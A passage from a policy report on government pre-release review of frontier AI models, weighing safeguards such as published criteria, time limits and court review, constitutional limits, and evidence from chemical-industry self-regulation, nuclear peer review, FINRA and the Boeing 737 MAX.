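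The pressure also falls unevenly on developers. In July the Congressional Research Service warned that gaps would appear if major developers stayed out or the criteria were too narrow. Campus Technology reported that the framework applies to proprietary models, which would leave out open-weight models, even though these can't be recalled after release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Small companies might therefore have to guess at rules that their biggest competitors helped to edit.

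### Which safeguards would have helped

Most of the proposed safeguards have a clear counterpart among the failures of 2026.

| Safeguard | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope, limited to a few severe dangers | Little by itself, because hacking would be on any list. A rule that the model must add danger beyond what others already offer might have kept Fable 5 on sale. |
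| Published criteria | Anthropic would have known which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal, and smaller developers could have read the framework. |
| Written reasons | Officials could not have relied on verbal evidence and an unexplained letter. |
| Equal treatment of equally capable models | Commerce would have had to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. |
| Time limits | The controls would have had an end date, as would the limits on GPT-5.6. |
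| Fast court review | A judge could have examined the export theory while the models were still offline. |
| Remedies in steps | Commerce could have ordered a better filter before cutting off every user. |
| An independent agency | The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic would have cast less doubt on the decision. |

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for graduated remedies. He says the government has no trusted, standard way to evaluate security risks and no proportionate response when it finds one, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. A new filter resolved the dispute, so an order to fix the filter within a set time might have achieved as much with far less disruption. That would work only for a model running on the developer's own servers.

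Published criteria would also guard against political favoritism in choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the public could not detect it if it did. The government says it withholds the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists. It could still publish the rules for choosing partners and let a congressional committee or a judge review the names.

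Time limits need a rule for what happens when they expire. The Brennan Center asks what would follow if the 30 days passed and officials hadn't finished testing or still disagreed with the developer about a fix. Allowing the release could put a dangerous model on the market because the agency was understaffed, while forbidding it would let the agency block any model by working slowly. A sensible compromise is to let the release proceed unless the agency persuades a judge that it has found a specific severe risk and needs a short extension.

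Court review has to be quick to be useful, because the ban lasted 18 days and an ordinary lawsuit takes months or years. One model is the federal court rule that a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same rule, the June controls would have lapsed on 26 June, or Commerce would have had to defend them before then.

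The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent agency. Such an agency would take longer to build and would need experts that the present agencies are losing. The Center reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and purged the leadership of the National Security Agency. Independence would have given people more reason to believe an agency that found the evidence against Fable 5 convincing, and would have made an unconvinced agency more likely to say so publicly, though it would not have made the evidence stronger.

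### What the Constitution allows

A statute requiring approval before release would face a First Amendment challenge. The Amendment probably protects the algorithms in a model's code and what people write with a model's help, but probably not the weights. To the extent that a release counts as speech, requiring approval for it resembles a prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before publication. Courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion.

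Courts sometimes allow the government to require approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and keep any restraint before the judge's ruling brief. A law that set firm deadlines and required the agency to sue to stop a release would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that let officials delay a decision indefinitely. Critics of the June action want similar safeguards.

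The major questions doctrine is another limit. The Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, and deciding which frontier models may go on sale plausibly qualifies. If it does, Congress would have to grant the power to block releases explicitly. The doctrine gives supporters of a new statute a good argument against relying on old export or emergency laws, and it adds to the doubts Ball and Frazier raised about a president acting alone.

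Due process would generally entitle a developer to notice and a chance to respond, although in an emergency the hearing can come shortly after the order. The government may not use its approval power to punish a company for its opinions or to dictate a model's political answers. Such demands would be hard to detect if officials made them in private, so requiring officials to put every condition of release in writing would protect free speech as well as the developer's business.

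## What self-regulation and mandates did in other industries

Governments have tested frontier models for only about three years, so people on every side of the debate draw arguments from industries with longer records. The chemical industry offers the best evidence on voluntary schemes, because researchers could compare the measured behavior of companies after they made a promise with that of companies that made none.

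### Responsible Care

A series of accidents in the 1980s badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation, especially the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices.

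The codes specified what companies had to set up but let them choose their own goals. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. A decade later, the association had not expelled any company for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar design in places where no law enforces them.

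King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is the best-known test of the programme. It compares members with the rest of the American chemical industry from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Federal rules had required plants to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

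Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, which may only mean that the programme attracted those that most needed help. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In the main regressions they improved more slowly, but only by about a ninth of the usual variation in a firm's yearly change. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that comparison is weak because it can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress on pollution, as the evidence that it slowed them down is much less secure.

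The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, however, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. An association that looked only at its members could have missed this difference and wrongly called the programme a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure towards the companies outside it, which would have partly protected its members. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, or have already made the easiest cuts.

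The same problem affects recent figures from the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 39% relative to output and energy use by 5%. Without equivalent figures for other companies, nobody can tell how much of this the programme caused.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

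Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, counting those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But this comparison makes the programme look less effective than it was if companies with hazardous plants were more likely to join.

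To get round this, the researchers looked for something that made companies more likely to join but had no direct effect on accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required it to control. A company with a high share had to pay for those controls anyway, so joining cost it little extra. Using this method, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

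The direction of that result is easier to believe than its size. It was significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. It also implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members may have run more dangerous plants, but the gap is very large.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain convincingly why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs the company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by being more careful. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company gains little from removing a pollutant that no law restricts. This gives the argument about externalities some support from data. It suggests that AI developers will voluntarily look hard for faults that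 hurt their own customers, such as an agent deleting a user's files, and less hard for abilities that help a criminal attack somebody else.

### Would outside auditors have fixed it?

King and Lenox thought that "informed outsiders" might have to investigate and punish companies. The industry moved some way towards this. An industry representative responded to their research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modernised management system and a security programme with third-party verification had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping the industry's programme "achieve its promise".

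Later studies are less favorable. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

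These results are a reason to doubt that the auditors companies are hiring under the White House accord will achieve much. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system and follows it, even if the company pollutes as much as before. The results don't prove that certification was useless, because serious accidents are rare and a modest effect could be hard to detect.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

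After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO relies mainly on embarrassment. Its inspectors grade each plant, and the operators' chief executives hear how their plants compare.

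Nuclear operators that ignored INPO risked having a regulator shut down their plants, a threat that Responsible Care lacked. Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then make its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

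The US nuclear industry is the best precedent for the combined schemes, but it is a single case without a comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The industry had fewer companies than chemicals, and regulation limited how much they competed, so an operator could spend a month fixing a fault without losing its customers to a plant in the next state.

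*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) offers broader evidence on when companies keep such promises, drawn from American industrial sites that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to policing themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which is discouraging because those are the sites a regulator most needs to change.

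Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement. Their result about inspections may matter more for AI than their result about threats, because CAISI and AISI see the models developers offer them, and nobody routinely checks what the companies do the rest of the time.

### Brokers who police brokers

FINRA, the private regulator that Hassabis took as his model for an AI standards body, has much more power than a trade association. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it, hears appeals against its penalties, and can overrule it.

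Critics say FINRA is still too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect, and that whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks the fines are so low that some big brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than pay for compliance.

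The most specific complaint is about FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA applied the label to no firms in its first year with this power, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it based its list on public records of complaints, regulatory actions and staff hired from expelled firms.

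None of this shows that direct regulation by the SEC would have been tougher. The label does show that a private regulator can have a power on paper without having a reason to use it against the firms that fund the regulator. A law that created a similar body for AI could require that body to publish what it did and why for every model that crossed a danger threshold.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

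The Boeing 737 MAX is a problem for those who, like Amodei, cite aviation as a model. Manufacturers have a duty to pass the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval process, but the agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so for decades it has delegated much of the work to manufacturers' employees. By the time Boeing developed the MAX, the company chose the employees who approved designs on the agency's behalf, and they reported to Boeing managers.

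The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. During development, the company made MCAS much more powerful and let it operate at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on a single sensor. A false reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

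The agency had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash but left it flying for more than four months. During that time it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In 2020 a House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. Boeing later agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

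So a requirement to pass can fail when the people who judge the result work for the company. It can also make matters worse because others rely on the result, as airlines and foreign regulators relied on the American certificate. The case is much weaker evidence against compulsory certification in general. Under the same system of delegation, large American airlines went from February 2009 until January 2025 without a passenger flight accident that killed more than one person. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer picks, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

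An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, probably more than the FAA was. The FAA delegated work to Boeing because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. AI developers have an even greater knowledge advantage over the European AI Office's small safety unit.

### What a company will accept to avoid a law

Nuclear operators answered to a regulator that already had its powers, but most AI developers outside Europe face only the possibility of stricter law. Economists have tried to work out how much difference that possibility makes. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement, knowing that the legislature may act if the polluter refuses. They published the analysis in a journal as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

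SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides, gives a simple model of when a firm accepts a voluntary agreement. If a law would cost the firm *L*, and refusing the agreement would lead to that law with probability *p*, the firm accepts any agreement that costs it up to *p* × *L*. If the law would cost $10 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm accepts a cost of up to $3 million. If the chance falls to 5%, it accepts only up to $500,000.

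A firm may also get more protection per dollar under a voluntary agreement, because it can choose the cheapest method. The last column of the table shows the case where a given amount of protection costs half as much under an agreement as under the law.

| Chance of a law if the firm refuses | Most the firm will accept | Protection, compared with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | 100% |
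| 30% | $3 million | 60% |
| 5% | $0.5 million | 10% |
| 0% | Nothing | None |

If the chance of legislation is 50%, the agreement can protect the public as well as the law would, at half the cost. This is the best theoretical argument for voluntary regimes, but it depends on a credible threat of legislation. An agreement can match the law only if *p* is at least the ratio of the voluntary cost to the legal cost. The figures in the table are upper limits, because a weak threat also weakens the regulator's bargaining position. A regulator that expects little from the legislature has reason to settle for less.

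In the model, a minister who rules out a law sets *p* close to zero, so the firm has no reason to do more than it would have done anyway. Reynolds may have weakened Britain's bargaining position when he rejected a legal duty to test, unless developers already thought a British law was unlikely. Trump's opposition to federal legislation has the same effect, although the export controls of June 2026 gave developers something else to fear.

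But *p* is the chance of a law *if the firm refuses*, so a government can safely make a conditional promise. It could promise not to legislate while every major developer submits its models for testing, and publish a bill that it will introduce if one stops. This would maintain the threat of a law and give developers the certainty they want, whereas an unconditional promise would give them that certainty without requiring testing in return.

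Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when several firms are involved, since each would like the others to bear the cost of preventing legislation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some firms in an industry may still have reason to join while the rest benefit from their efforts. This looks much like AI today, where a handful of well-known developers sign most of the agreements. Partial participation may be good enough for pollution, where the industry's total is what matters, but it is less reassuring for AI, since one company outside the agreement could release a dangerous model.

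Companies can also lobby to reduce the threat of legislation. Glachant (2003) models this in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, where lobbying helps determine the chance that legislation passes. In the example above, if a firm could lower that chance from 30% to 5%, the largest cost it could be made to accept would fall by $2.5 million, so it might spend up to that much on lobbyists. A voluntary scheme can also reduce the threat without any lobbying, if legislators decide that the problem is under control. This undermines the scheme, because the threat was what made companies join. *Voluntary Regulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Inaraja Vera, discusses the risk that voluntary rules suppress later mandatory ones.

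*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews the research on such threats and cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat. Short and Toffel's finding that explicit threats go with weaker follow-through is probably consistent with this, since a threat can get a company to sign a commitment it doesn't want to carry out, and only regular inspection will then reveal whether it does.

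### Where AI is different

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, all of which suffer if one of them causes a disaster. A small institute should be able to know every developer well, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew every operator. But AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, are racing each other, and peer pressure is less likely to work on a company whose peers would gain from its delay.

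Having few companies also makes it harder to learn whether a policy works. King and Lenox had ten years of data on about 1,500 firms and still couldn't tell for certain whether Responsible Care slowed its members' progress. With a dozen developers, most of which have signed some voluntary commitment, there is hardly any comparison group. Researchers will have to rely on detailed accounts of individual companies, the kind of evidence behind INPO's reputation.

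AI changes faster than these industries did, which weakens every one of these precedents. Responsible Care took more than 15 years to go from self-assessment to compulsory certification. Boeing delivered the first MAX more than five years after launching the program, whereas leading AI developers release new models every few months. A regulator that learned as slowly as the chemical industry would still be fixing its first rules long after the models they covered had gone out of use. This is another reason to let an agency update its requirements, and a reason not to copy any older industry's rulebook.

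A bigger difference is how well the risks can be tested. Regulators can measure a plant's emissions, and engineers mostly know what makes an aircraft crash, although Boeing's managers didn't pass on what their engineers knew. AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. An AI version of FINRA or the FAA would have to develop its tests while enforcing them, so its early findings would deserve less trust than an aircraft certificate.

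The evidence against Responsible Care exists only because the government made all large plants report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. King and Lenox note that their investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. A duty to disclose incidents and test results would let researchers judge voluntary AI schemes in the same way, and it wouldn't depend on mature tests. It would be useful even to people who expect those schemes to succeed.

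The harm from AI may occur far from the company that caused it. A chemical explosion kills the company's own workers, and a crashed airliner is easily traced to its manufacturer. But someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers may be in another country, and investigators may never learn which model it was. In that respect, a dangerous AI ability is more like pollution than like an industrial accident, and Responsible Care's members did no better than non-members on pollution.
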